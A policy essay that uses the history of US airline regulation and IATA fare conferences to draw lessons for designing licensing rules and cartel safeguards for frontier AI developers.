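GAO tried to estimate what passengers nationwide would have paid under looser regulation. It started from a 1972 study in which the economist Theodore Keeler adjusted the trunk airlines' costs to reflect PSA's way of operating. GAO corrected some of his statistics and applied the method to 110 routes for each year from 1969 to 1974. Actual fares averaged 22% to 52% above its estimates, depending on the year, which put the overpayment at $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO warned that these figures showed only the rough size of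 the savings. They depend heavily on the assumption that a national airline could fill its planes as PSA did.

### Where the profit went

The airlines were not very profitable, despite their high fares. John Robson, the Board's chairman from 1975 to 1977, cited an article in American's in-flight magazine which said that the industry had only once in twenty-five years earned the 12% return the Board allowed.

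This happened because the Board controlled fares but the Act forbade it to limit flights or equipment. Suppose a flight with 120 seats costs $3,000 to operate. At a fare of $50 it needs 60 passengers to cover its cost, but at a fixed fare of $100 it needs only 30. Because an airline cannot attract passengers with a lower fare, it will add a flight whenever it expects to win 30 passengers, even if they all come from a rival. The rival does the same, and both end up flying half-empty planes. An essay published by Caltech made this argument about the regulated coast-to-coast fare of $178, which covered the cost of an extra flight even with very few passengers on board.

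Airlines also competed on comfort. Kennedy complained of rivalry in steaks, films and flight attendants' clothes. Robson thought that most of the savings from jet aircraft, which arrived around 1960, had gone into excess flights instead of lower fares or higher profits. Travellers did benefit from the convenience of frequent flights and the pleasure of an empty seat beside them. GAO acknowledged that cheaper flights would have been more crowded and perhaps less frequent. But the success of PSA and Southwest suggests that many people would have preferred lower fares.

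A price cartel among AI licensees could have the same effect. If they agreed only on price, they would compete for customers by offering faster service and more capable models. The cartel might then speed up the race the licensing regime was supposed to slow down, while customers paid more.

### How the Board lost its powers

Kennedy's Senate subcommittee investigated the Board in 1975. It held ten days of public hearings with 72 witnesses and sent questionnaires to every airline and to the Board, according to *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (Kennedy, 1976). The hearings led the Board to set up a review committee, which recommended deregulation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. The subcommittee reached the same conclusion in its January 1976 report.

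President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman in 1977. Under Kahn, the Board approved deep discounts and began to let several airlines onto the same route, mostly using powers it had always had. Kahn later wrote in *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* that deregulation had not suddenly begun with the Act of Congress in October 1978. The old statute had therefore permitted a good deal of entry all along, but had left the choice to the Board.

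Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act by 83 votes to 9 in the Senate and 363 to 8 in the House. The Act added the "encouragement of entry into air transportation markets by new air carriers" to the Board's aims and reversed the burden of proof. An applicant still had to show that it was fit, but opponents now had to show that the service would be inconsistent with the public convenience and necessity. The Board lost its control over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed at the start of 1985.

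Many new airlines started, and the intrastate airlines expanded across state lines. Fares fell, and even accounts hostile to deregulation, such as New America's *Hard Landing*, accept that they fell in the first years. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that by the early 1990s fares were about a fifth lower than they would have been under regulation.

Many airlines also failed, and by the early 1990s the industry had seen more than 150 bankruptcies and 50 mergers. Braniff, one of the ten remaining trunk airlines, collapsed in 1982 after rushing to claim new routes because it believed regulation would return. Airline officials had predicted that Eastern, Pan American and Trans World would be insolvent within months, according to FEE, a free-market think tank. They were badly wrong about the timing, but Eastern and Pan American did close in 1991, and American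 absorbed Trans World in 2001.

### Were the defenders right?

The airlines' main argument was stability. Casey said that they could not make huge long-term investments without it, and that insurance companies, which had once financed at least 85% of the country's aircraft, were refusing to lend while Congress debated the bill. Regulation did protect the trunk airlines from bankruptcy, and their employees and shareholders lost that protection after 1978. But regulation was much less successful at attracting capital. Robson noted that only a few airlines had received any private investment between 1969 and about 1975, because the industry's finances were so poor.

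Rasenberger pointed out that air fares rose by 3.9% a year from 1964 to 1974, while consumer prices rose by 4.7%. Fares therefore fell by about 7% in real terms over the decade. This does not refute GAO's estimate, because fares can fall and still be far above what a more efficient airline would charge.

The defenders also said that profits from busy routes paid for flights to small towns. Kennedy's investigators examined several airlines' books and found no significant cross-subsidy of this kind. Casey's own example was the short flight from San Diego to Los Angeles, which American sold below its full cost to fill its planes to Chicago and New York, but an unregulated airline might well do the same.

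Regulation had not preserved air service to small towns either. Kennedy said that a third of all the communities in the country had lost their Board-regulated airline over fifteen years, and that small commuter airlines outside the Board's control had replaced about two thirds of those services. Colodny replied that half of the 157 places dropped between 1962 and 1976 had produced fewer than five passengers a day. This may excuse the airlines for leaving, but it also undermines the claim that regulation protected such places. The 1978 Act subsidised flights to small towns directly. New America still blames deregulation for cutting off large parts of the country, and some towns did lose flights.

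The defenders were most clearly right about concentration. Colodny warned that a few rich airlines would overwhelm the others, and in 2026 the country's three largest airlines, American, Delta and United, had all received automatic certificates in 1939. The American Prospect's *Confessions of an Airline Deregulator* (1992) says reformers had believed airlines did not need to be big to be efficient, and lists this among the ideas that had turned out badly.

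But the industry had also been concentrating under regulation. In *Competition without Apology*, Kleit (1991), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, attributed the later increase largely to mergers that the Department of Transportation allowed in the mid-1980s. The department expected the threat of new entry to keep fares down even where one airline dominated an airport. Kleit also noted that concentration had risen nationally but not on individual routes, where airlines compete for passengers. Still, the experience suggests that open entry does not remove the need for merger control. A regime that let new AI developers in but allowed the largest licensees to buy them could end up with as few competitors as a closed one.

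### Two licences from two agencies

Congress could abolish the Board and keep safety licences because a different agency issued them. A reorganisation in 1940 had left economic regulation with the Board and moved most safety work to a separate body, whose successor, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was created in 1958. GAO explained that the FAA certified aircraft, pilots, mechanics and airports whether or not the Board regulated the airline that used them. PSA and Southwest had therefore met federal safety rules throughout, which showed that an airline could meet them without the Board finding that the public needed it.

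Casey disputed that the two subjects were so separate. He said that airline managements set tougher standards for training and equipment than the FAA did, which implies that an airline under financial pressure might lower them. But GAO cited studies from the regulated years that found no correlation between airlines' profits and their fatality rates.

The division would be harder to maintain for AI. Few people thought that a new airline would make existing airlines less safe, but many supporters of AI licensing fear that a new developer would make existing developers less safe. A regulator who agrees with them will treat the number of developers as a safety question and may refuse a competent applicant because there are enough already, which would in effect revive the old test of public necessity. The law could at least require the regulator to decide on any limit openly, in a separate proceeding,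 instead of refusing applicants one at a time.

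## Writing an entry rule that a new AI developer can meet

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept newcomers out under a law that listed competition among its aims, so the drafters of an AI licensing law should pay more attention to procedure than to stated aims. They would have to decide whether to limit the number of licences, who grants them, who may object, how long a decision may take, whether small developers are exempt, and whether a licensee may publish its model's weights. Established developers could use any of these provisions to keep newcomers out.

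### A fixed number or a standard

A fixed number of licences makes supervision easier. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that there were benefits to having fewer developers at the leading edge to keep an eye on, but he also wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

A scarce licence is valuable, so its holders will lobby to keep it scarce. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) described how this happened with American radio frequencies. The government expected broadcast licences to promote competition and diverse voices, but the industry got those expectations weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the holders' business. Radio at least has a technical reason for a limit, because stations on the same frequency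 interfere with each other. AI models don't interfere with each other in this way, so a cap on developers needs some other justification.

If every applicant that meets a standard gets a licence, incumbents will try to get their own methods written into the standard. A rule that required a security department of 200 people would exclude a start-up with 20 people and better security. The FCC avoids this problem for household electronics by regulating effects. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's criteria for signals, but the manufacturer was free to choose the design. An AI regulator could similarly require that hired attackers fail to steal a model's weights, and leave the defences to the developer. Such tests are harder to write for dangerous capabilities, where experts still disagree about what to measure.

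### Who decides, and who may object

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing for models above a compute threshold. Amodei heads Anthropic, so this is an incumbent's proposal. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. A government agency or government-authorised private evaluators could run the tests.

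Private evaluators can probably hire experts faster than a government. But evaluators will depend on their largest customers if developers choose and pay them. A regulator could reduce this dependence by assigning evaluators itself. An industry body would have a worse conflict of interest, because incumbents would be judging their future rivals.

A government agency is more independent in principle. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue the developers instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried more about expertise, and told the witnesses that their companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientists.

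An international regime must also settle which country's regulator decides on a licence. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the regulator in the applicant's own country would decide, and it might protect a national favourite. If every participating state accepted the others' licences, an applicant refused at home could apply elsewhere, though some states might then compete to offer the easiest licence.

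Incumbents should have some way to object to a new developer's application, since they may know about a dangerous flaw that the regulator has missed. But they should not be able to argue that the market needs no more developers, as incumbents did in the airline cases. The law could let them submit safety evidence in writing by an early deadline, without making them parties to the case or letting them appeal. It should also keep the applicant's technical file from them, so that they can't use an objection to study a rival's methods.

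### How long a decision may take

A developer falls behind while it waits for a licence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times during an 18-month licensing decision, a 32-fold increase. If the leading models could do eight-hour tasks when the developer applied, they could do 256-hour tasks, more than six weeks of full-time work, when it got its answer.

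| Time to decide | Growth in task length at the frontier |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold |

The applicant's loss would be smaller than this, because it could keep improving its methods below the threshold and learn from what the leaders publish. If incumbents also need approval for each new model, a slow regulator delays them as well. Delay does the most damage where incumbents already have a developer's licence and only the newcomer is waiting for one.

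Some delay is reasonable. Altman said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it, and a regulator may need as long to review an unfamiliar company. A deadline of three to six months would still be far shorter than the time the airline cases took.

The drafters then have to decide what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. The Ford White House's aviation bill would have granted the certificate automatically, but automatic approval would be reckless for an AI system that might help someone make a biological weapon. The rule could instead stop the regulator from approving any incumbent's next model until it has decided the overdue application. Incumbents would then want a quick decision as much as the applicant does. However, a hopeless applicant could hold up the whole industry, so this restriction should cover only applications that have passed a short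 preliminary check.

### The dispute over capture

Critics think the leading developers want licensing because it would keep others out. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He asked the senators to put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and to leave room for start-ups and open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a professor who also supported licensing, warned that heavy rules could keep out small companies because only big ones could meet them. But the witness from IBM, another big company, doubted that the country needed a new agency.

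Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation to Altman's proposal. In the theory's standard example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. Altman could fit both roles. The theory doesn't show that he was insincere, because a sincere supporter can also profit from a bad rule.

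Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most detailed case against licences in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that falling costs would make it impossible to enforce. Training an image classifier to a given level became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for under $1 million. They thought licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most, while a handful of companies controlled the best models. If thousands of applications used the same model, a single security flaw in it would expose them all.

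Their argument about costs is weaker against a threshold that rises with the frontier, because each leading model has tended to cost more than the last, but the one about concentration applies to any threshold.

The dispute became more personal when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on his team came from wealthy technology circles. In March 2026 Sacks objected to "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", a remark that MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan site, quoted with approval.

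By August Sacks was calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and an advantage for China. The investor Gavin Baker added that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn argued that regulation and competition can coexist, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. His example is a fair defence of safety standards, but it does not support a cap.

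Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. His main example was size thresholds, and he also cited stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He added that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power.

Exempting small developers from licensing would keep it from crushing them, provided the thresholds are high enough. But a new developer might still be unable to take the lead, because it would lose its exemption as it caught up, just as it began to threaten the incumbents' profits.

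### Exempting small developers

Suppose that the required tests and paperwork cost every developer $50 million. That is 0.5% of a $10 billion development budget but 25% of a $200 million one, so the smaller developer would have to give up a quarter of its research to comply.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law is therefore less generous to smaller companies than Amodei suggested when he wrote that it completely exempts those below $500 million.

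| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

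So Amodei was wrong to say "completely", but right that the expensive duties fall on large companies. Smaller companies have little to do under SB 53 and do not face its civil penalties. The law also requires no licence, so it is evidence about where to put a threshold but not about how a licensing body would behave.

A sharp threshold might lead a developer to stay small or sell itself to an incumbent. If passing $500 million in revenue triggered a $50 million cost, a company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need another $250 million in revenue to make up for it. To avoid this, the law could phase in the duties, or the regulator could run the tests and charge developers in proportion to their budgets. If five developers spent $10 billion each and a newcomer spent $200 million, six sets of tests at $50 million each would cost $300 million. A levy of 0.6% of each developer's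 budget would cover that, and the newcomer would pay $1.2 million instead of $50 million.

Lawmakers also have to choose what to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for covering companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development each year, for example $1 billion. They noted that training compute is getting harder to define because nobody has settled whether to count failed runs or the computing used to generate training data. Developers could exploit that uncertainty to keep a model just under a compute threshold. Training compute has also become a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

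A rule based on spending is easier to check and spares start-ups, but a company that spends little can still build something dangerous, a caveat that SB 53 includes. It is probably best to exempt small developers from paperwork and fees but not from tests for the worst dangers. Incumbents could exploit a broader exemption by paying a small company to do their riskiest training. SB 53 partly prevents this by counting affiliates' revenue, but only where one company controls the other.

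### Open weights under a licence

Published weights help newcomers as well as customers, because a new developer can build on them instead of paying to train a model from scratch. The former FCC chairman considered open models a way around the dominance of the large companies, but also compared them to pirate radio, because anyone could use them without a licence. A regulator that withdraws a licence still can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

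Incumbents with closed models could press for a ban on open release as a security measure. A fairer rule would permit open release if the model passes the danger tests after testers have tried to remove its safeguards, as a malicious user would. A model that failed could stay closed and be tested again once defences had improved. SB 53 allows open release, since it counts letting others copy or modify a model as a form of deployment. Amodei also favours allowing open-weight models, with tests as they approach the frontier.

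### Countries without a leading developer

Countries could also be newcomers. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, proposed that middle-sized economies build frontier models together. By their figures, the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They projected that the most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion. Sharing the cost of training makes sense because it stays the same however many countries use the model.

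The partners would pool computing power, researchers and specialised data. The EU planned five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers, 87 came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China, though that count includes people who had moved to America long ago. The cost projections may also be too low. The blueprint's own figure for a training run is about $1.1 billion, but it acknowledges that Amodei expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

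These countries have reason not to rely on imports. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the British government began to study the consequences of losing access to American models, according to Kahn. Open models reduce this dependence, but Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push to stop their release as the models become more dangerous.

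A licensing law written for single companies could accidentally exclude such a partnership, because the partnership would have data centres in several countries and no compliance record. The law should let a group of states apply jointly and accept test results in place of a record. The partnership would also need American chips, so a licence would be of little use if the United States could refuse to sell them. Once licensed, the partners might behave like other incumbents, since the blueprint offers their own industries privileged access to the models.

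### Reserving places for newcomers

A regulator can also set aside scarce capacity for new developers. The EU has done something similar for airlines at crowded airports since 1993. An airline needs a slot to take off or land at a given time, and it keeps a series of slots from one year to the next if it uses them at least 80% of the time. New, returned and forfeited slots go into a pool, and newcomers have first claim on half of it.

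This rule has done little to challenge the dominant airlines, because incumbents rarely give up good slots. If an airport has 1,000 slots a day and 20 of them enter the pool, newcomers get 10, or 1% of the total. An airline also stops counting as a newcomer once it has a handful of slots, which is usually too few to compete seriously. In 2011 the European Commission proposed a wider definition, partly because the rule was scattering slots among airlines too small to become real rivals.

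An AI regulator should therefore reserve a share of total capacity for newcomers, not just a share of what incumbents leave over, until they are big enough to compete. It could reserve evaluators' time, so that incumbents' many models do not fill the testing queue, or it could reserve computing power on public machines. SB 53 provides for a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds the work. Newcomers should also have to wait some years before transferring reserved capacity to an incumbent. The EU makes new airlines wait two years before exchanging or transferring most of their reserved slots.

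### If a cap is justified

An entry rule that new developers can meet is harder to write if each extra developer makes an accident more likely. A cap on the number of developers might then be right even though it raises prices, and the law would have to include a way for new developers to replace old ones.

Licences could run for fixed terms that end in different years. With five licences and five-year terms, developers would compete for one licence each year. In the model of collusion used earlier, a cartel of five breaks up if the yearly chance of entry exceeds about 16%, so newcomers would have to win about one in six of these contests. That is a minimum, because the model assumes that an entrant ends the cartel, while a newcomer that replaces a member may join it. Short terms also carry a safety risk, because a licensee that expects to lose its licence may rush to release what it has.

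The method of choosing the winner matters as much as the length of the term. In an auction, incumbents can bid with the profits they made because of the cap. A comparison of safety records also favours incumbents, because only they have records at the frontier. A lottery among all qualified applicants favours nobody, but it could replace an excellent developer with a barely adequate one. The regulator could instead automatically renew the licences of developers with outstanding safety records and allocate the rest by lottery.

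Regulators should not copy the airports' 80% rule to free up places. Airlines flew nearly empty planes in early 2020 to keep their slots, until the EU suspended the rule. An AI developer that had to use its licence or lose it would train models it had no other reason to train, which would defeat the purpose of the cap. If one licensee buys another, however, regulators should give the spare licence to a newcomer. Otherwise the number of developers will shrink, as the number of trunk airlines did.

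The cap should expire every two or three years unless the regulator publishes evidence that another developer would still add more risk than benefit. Without an expiry date, incumbents would have to defend the cap only once.

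## Limiting what licensees may settle together: the airline fare conferences

Even if the entry rule is fair, licensed developers will need to meet, if only to agree on how to test their models, and the law has to settle what else they may discuss. The law let airlines settle too much together. For decades, members of their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), worked on safety at some meetings and fixed international fares at others, and most of the governments concerned approved.

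### How governments came to approve a cartel

In November 1944, governments met in Chicago to plan international aviation after the war. They agreed on technical rules but not on which airlines could fly where, or at what price. The Spectator (1946) recalled that Britain thought international regulation of air traffic was common sense, while the American delegation opposed it. Airlines founded IATA in Havana in April 1945, with 57 members from 31 countries. Governments insisted on overseeing fares but had no practical way to work them out. By IATA's own account, they left this to meetings of the airlines, called Traffic Conferences, and kept the right of final approval.

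American airlines carried about 60% of the world's passengers and were the most efficient, so other countries expected to lose a price war. Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American, tried to slash transatlantic fares in 1945 but failed, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *The Shape of Things to Come*. In February 1946 the United States and Britain compromised at Bermuda. Britain gave up prior limits on the number of flights, and the United States accepted government control of fares. *U.S. Air Transportation Policy*, a law review comment, describes this bargain as the pattern for American agreements with more than sixty countries over the next thirty years. In his statement on the agreement (Truman Library, 1946), President Truman defended the system for setting fares as protection against rate wars, which countries with depleted treasuries feared.

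Under the terms in the UK Foreign Office's *Final Act of the Civil Aviation Conference* (1946), an airline had to file a new fare with both governments at least thirty days before it took effect. Either government had fifteen days to object, and if the two could not agree, the objecting government could stop the service from running at that price. Fares had to be reasonable in light of costs, a reasonable profit and what other airlines charged. The comparison with other airlines allowed a government to object to a fare simply because it was lower than everyone else's.

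The agreement also recorded that the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to domestic routes, would approve IATA's conferences for one year. The Board did so eight days after the signing, according to the catalogue entry for its *International Air Transport Association Traffic Conference* (1946). By April the Board's members were "highly critical" of the first North Atlantic fare agreement and were cross-examining the American airlines about it, Aviation News (1946) reported.

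### From a proposal to a fine

In the 1950s, an airline that wanted a lower fare between New York and London had to propose it to a Traffic Conference, where its rivals could reject it. A resolution needed the support of every airline taking part, a rule that IATA still applies, and it then bound them all. One airline with old aircraft or high costs could therefore block a cut that the others wanted. The members haggled for several years before allowing a cheaper tourist class in May 1952, at $486 for a return trip between New York and London. Sheehan (1953), in *International Air Transport Association (IATA)*, mentioned a conference at Cannes that lasted 37 days.

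The agreed fare then went to governments. *Conferences of Carriers by Sea* (Kharasch, 1956) explained that the Board could approve or reject an agreement involving an American airline but could not amend it. Most other countries made IATA's fares a condition of the right to land, so an airline that undercut them risked losing its routes, a punishment that most private cartels lack.

Many of these governments were also poor judges of a fair price because they owned the airlines. In the early 1960s nearly twenty foreign airlines, most of them losing their governments' money, wanted changes that would raise North Atlantic fares by 5%. The United States opposed the increase almost alone, according to TIME, partly because most of the passengers were American. An AI regime would have a similar problem if the states that reviewed licensees' agreements also owned licensees or favoured a domestic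 one.

American approval gave the fare agreements antitrust immunity, without which they would have been illegal under the per se rule. Under the later version of the statute, as the U.S. Department of Justice described it in 2003, the regulator had to reject an agreement that substantially reduced competition unless the agreement met a serious transport need or brought important public benefits, which could include good foreign relations. The regulator also had to find that no reasonably available, less harmful arrangement would achieve the same result. If it approved an anticompetitive agreement on these grounds, it had to grant the immunity needed to carry the agreement out.

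The last step was enforcement. IATA's investigators looked for airlines that sold below the agreed fare, and IATA could fine them. Cheating was still common. In the early 1970s an American investigation uncovered about half a billion dollars a year in illegal rebates on transatlantic tickets. Nineteen airlines accepted fines and court orders, so the US government was in effect punishing airlines for charging too little.

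Shipping lines had a similar exemption from American antitrust law, but their cartels were much less secure. Any ship could carry cargo between any two countries without a treaty or a certificate, so newcomers could always enter the trade. When a price war broke out on the route from Japan to the American west coast in 1953, rates fell to 30% to 40% of their earlier level, and some lines charged less than it cost to load and unload the goods. Kharasch thought this freedom of entry was the basic difference between the two industries. If AI licences are scarce, newcomers can't enter as freely, which is a reason to be stricter about meetings between licensees.

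### What passengers paid

The best comparison for IATA's fares is with those of Loftleidir, or Icelandic Airlines, which refused to join IATA. The Board gave it a transatlantic permit in 1952. Its fares appear in TIME's *Sparrow in the Treetop*, from the late 1950s, and in another TIME report from about 1964.

| Fare | IATA airlines | Loftleidir | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to London, return, late 1950s | $522 | $469.20 | 10% |
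| New York to Oslo, return, late 1950s | $590.60 | $472.20 | 20% |
| New York to London, one way, about 1964 | $263 | $231 | 12% |
| New York to Oslo, one way, about 1964 | $305 | $250 | 18% |

Part of the saving compensated passengers for a longer trip. In 1964 Loftleidir's propeller aircraft took 16 hours to reach London, while jets took six. But Loftleidir filled 80% of its seats, against 52% for Pan American and 42% for Air France. If those averages held on the London route and everyone paid the fares in the table, Loftleidir earned about $185 per seat, counting empty ones, and Pan American about $137. Loftleidir made a good profit without subsidy, while many larger airlines lost money on the Atlantic. IATA's fares were therefore partly paying for empty seats, much like the domestic fares the Board approved.

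Loftleidir's prices were probably not fully competitive either. It planned to keep its fares an average of 20% below IATA's, so it could charge more when the cartel did.

Charter airlines were a bigger threat, because they sold whole flights to groups and did not have to charge IATA's fares. They carried up to 28% of international traffic in 1972, even though an IATA rule was meant to confine cheap transatlantic charters to "affinity groups", such as clubs whose members travelled together. In 1973 Britain, the United States and Canada replaced that system with one that let anyone buy a charter seat by booking ahead. The first passengers flew from Manchester to Toronto and back for £45 on Freddie Laker's airline. Laker had been trying since 1971 to start a cheap scheduled service between London and New York, and did so in 1977. By October 1980 his bookable fares were about half his rivals'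 standard economy fares and well below their advance-purchase fares.

### Seats and sandwiches

Airlines that cannot compete on price usually compete on comfort, so IATA regulated comfort too. When its members introduced economy class on the Atlantic in April 1958, they standardised the seating and limited the food to simple, cold, inexpensive sandwiches, according to TIME's *How the Great Sandwich War of 1958 Changed the Way We Eat*. IATA feared that unrestrained competition would harm both safety and quality.

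Pan American served ordinary sandwiches and complained that its European rivals were serving full meals on bread. Scandinavian Airlines (SAS), for instance, offered five slices of ox tongue with asparagus, carrots and a lettuce heart. IATA held a special meeting in London and ruled for Pan American. A sandwich had to include "a substantial and visible" piece of bread, and could not contain smoked salmon, oysters, caviar or lobster. IATA also fined SAS $20,000 over a sales letter that mocked the American sandwiches. One airline told TIME that it would keep serving the same food and, if necessary, roll up the ham so the bread showed (*So Much for the Sandwich*).

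The Bermuda agreement left airlines free to add flights, and they did. *N. Atlantic "A Shambles"* reported that IATA's director general complained in the 1970s of massive overcapacity and rampant malpractice on the North Atlantic. AI licensees that fixed prices would be under similar pressure to agree on response speed, usage limits and the quality of each model. Some of those agreements could easily pass for safety measures. For example, a limit on how long an AI agent may work unattended could prevent accidents, but could also stop a developer from selling a better service.

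### Did one ticket need one price?

IATA's best argument for common fares was that they let a passenger cross the world on several airlines with a single ticket, a practice called interlining. The airlines had to divide the fare, and that was easier if they all charged the same.

Some of this cooperation was clearly useful. Each airline used to sign a separate contract with every travel agent who sold its tickets. Sheehan, IATA's legal drafting officer, described how IATA replaced these with one standard contract for each agent, more than 7,000 in all. A small amendment then took about 7,000 notices instead of well over 100,000. None of this required the airlines to agree on fares. But rivals that bargain jointly over contract terms can easily add a price to them, as IATA did from 1956 to 1975, when it capped the agents' commission at 7% of the ticket price.

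A ticket covering more than one airline needed a standard format, a promise by each airline to accept the others' tickets, and a way to share the revenue. Suppose a passenger flies from New York to London on one airline for $260 and on to Athens on another for $140. If each airline publishes what it charges to carry another airline's passengers, the seller can add the two prices, collect $400 and pay each airline its share. The airlines that compete between New York and London need not agree on anything. IATA had 67 members in 1953, so private contracts between every pair would have required 2,211 contracts, while published prices would have required 67 lists. Working from those lists by hand would still have been slow, so the argument for a common fare was stronger in 1946 than later.

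The argument mostly failed when regulators tested it. In 2001 the European Commission objected that IATA had not shown that joint cargo rates were necessary for interlining within Europe, and IATA agreed to stop setting them there. In *DOT Proposes Revoking IATA's Antitrust Exemption*, the U.S. Department of Transportation tentatively found that airlines could set interline fares without the conferences. By then many large airlines belonged to alliances, whose members sell tickets on one another's flights. The alliances' success shows that one-ticket travel doesn't require a price agreement across the whole industry, but it doesn't prove that such travel works without any price agreement, because many alliances had antitrust immunity of their own.

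### How the protection ended

By the late 1970s charters and Laker had made the agreed fares hard to sustain, and the Board was losing faith in price regulation at home. In 1978 the Board ordered IATA to show cause why it should keep its immunity. According to IATA's own history, this challenge came just as the old way of running the conferences needed to change anyway. IATA reorganised so that an airline could join the trade association without taking part in fare-setting.

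The Board never carried out the order. Under President Reagan, it postponed the end of immunity while diplomats negotiated. The airlines held their first North Atlantic conference in four years and agreed to raise most fares. Laker went bankrupt in February 1982, and its estate later accused IATA members of conspiring to undercut the airline.

The Department of Transportation took over the Board's international powers and in 1985 gave the conferences indefinite immunity on foreign policy grounds, although it had found that they substantially reduced competition. It required IATA to apply again after five years. The department opened the new review in 1990 and had still not reached a decision in May 2003, when the Department of Justice urged it to start the review again. IATA kept its immunity throughout.

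Meanwhile, the Department of Transportation had also begun to weaken the conferences by granting alliances immunity only if their members stopped setting fares through IATA on routes between their home countries and the United States. An IATA official told FlightGlobal in the 1990s that airlines would have little reason to attend the conferences if half their competitors stayed away.

In *International Air Transport Association Tariff Conference Proceeding* (2007), the U.S. Department of Transportation withdrew its approval of the conferences for fares and cargo rates between the United States and Europe or Australia, effective June 30, 2007. The EU phased out its exemption for passenger fares at about the same time. The U.S. withdrawal came 29 years after the Board's order and 61 years after the Board approved the conferences for one year.

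### Rules for licensees' meetings

AI licensees should discuss safety and commercial matters in separate bodies with different staff. The safety body could agree on tests and share incident reports, while the commercial body could set data formats that help customers switch between models. Neither should discuss prices. IATA held separate technical and fare meetings within one organisation. In 1953 its Technical Conference brought 150 people from airlines, manufacturers and government agencies to Puerto Rico, and its fare conferences met in Honolulu that November. Today its conferences on passenger services and passenger fares operate jointly, which suggests that the separation will last only if the law requires it.

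Separate staff will not make the AI safety body neutral. In 1953, IATA's Technical Committee warned that a new code on aircraft performance should not impose "theoretical and uneconomic restrictions". The committee may have been right, but it was an industry body arguing for rules that would cost airlines less. The regulator and outside researchers should therefore attend the AI safety body's meetings.

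The separation would also hide information that safety engineers need. If a filter against questions about biological weapons added 10% to the cost of each answer, engineers would want to know, because developers may be tempted to switch off an expensive filter. But licensees would also learn from that figure how much their rivals' costs had risen, and they might all raise prices by 10%. The regulator could collect the costs and publish only a range, though engineers would then find it harder to learn why one developer's filter was cheaper than another's.

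Licensees should publish the agendas and minutes of their meetings. In 2003 the Department of Justice used the minutes of an IATA cargo conference against IATA, which had argued that its agreement would help to maintain good relations with other countries. The minutes recorded a Thai airline's warning that its own government would probably not approve the agreement. Full publication would be dangerous for some AI incidents, because a precise account of how someone got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. Developers might also stop reporting embarrassing near misses. Licensees could publish their agendas and decisions promptly, give the complete record to the safety and competition authorities at once, and withhold technical details from the public until they have fixed the problem. Independent researchers would then get those details later, and some might have found a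 better fix.

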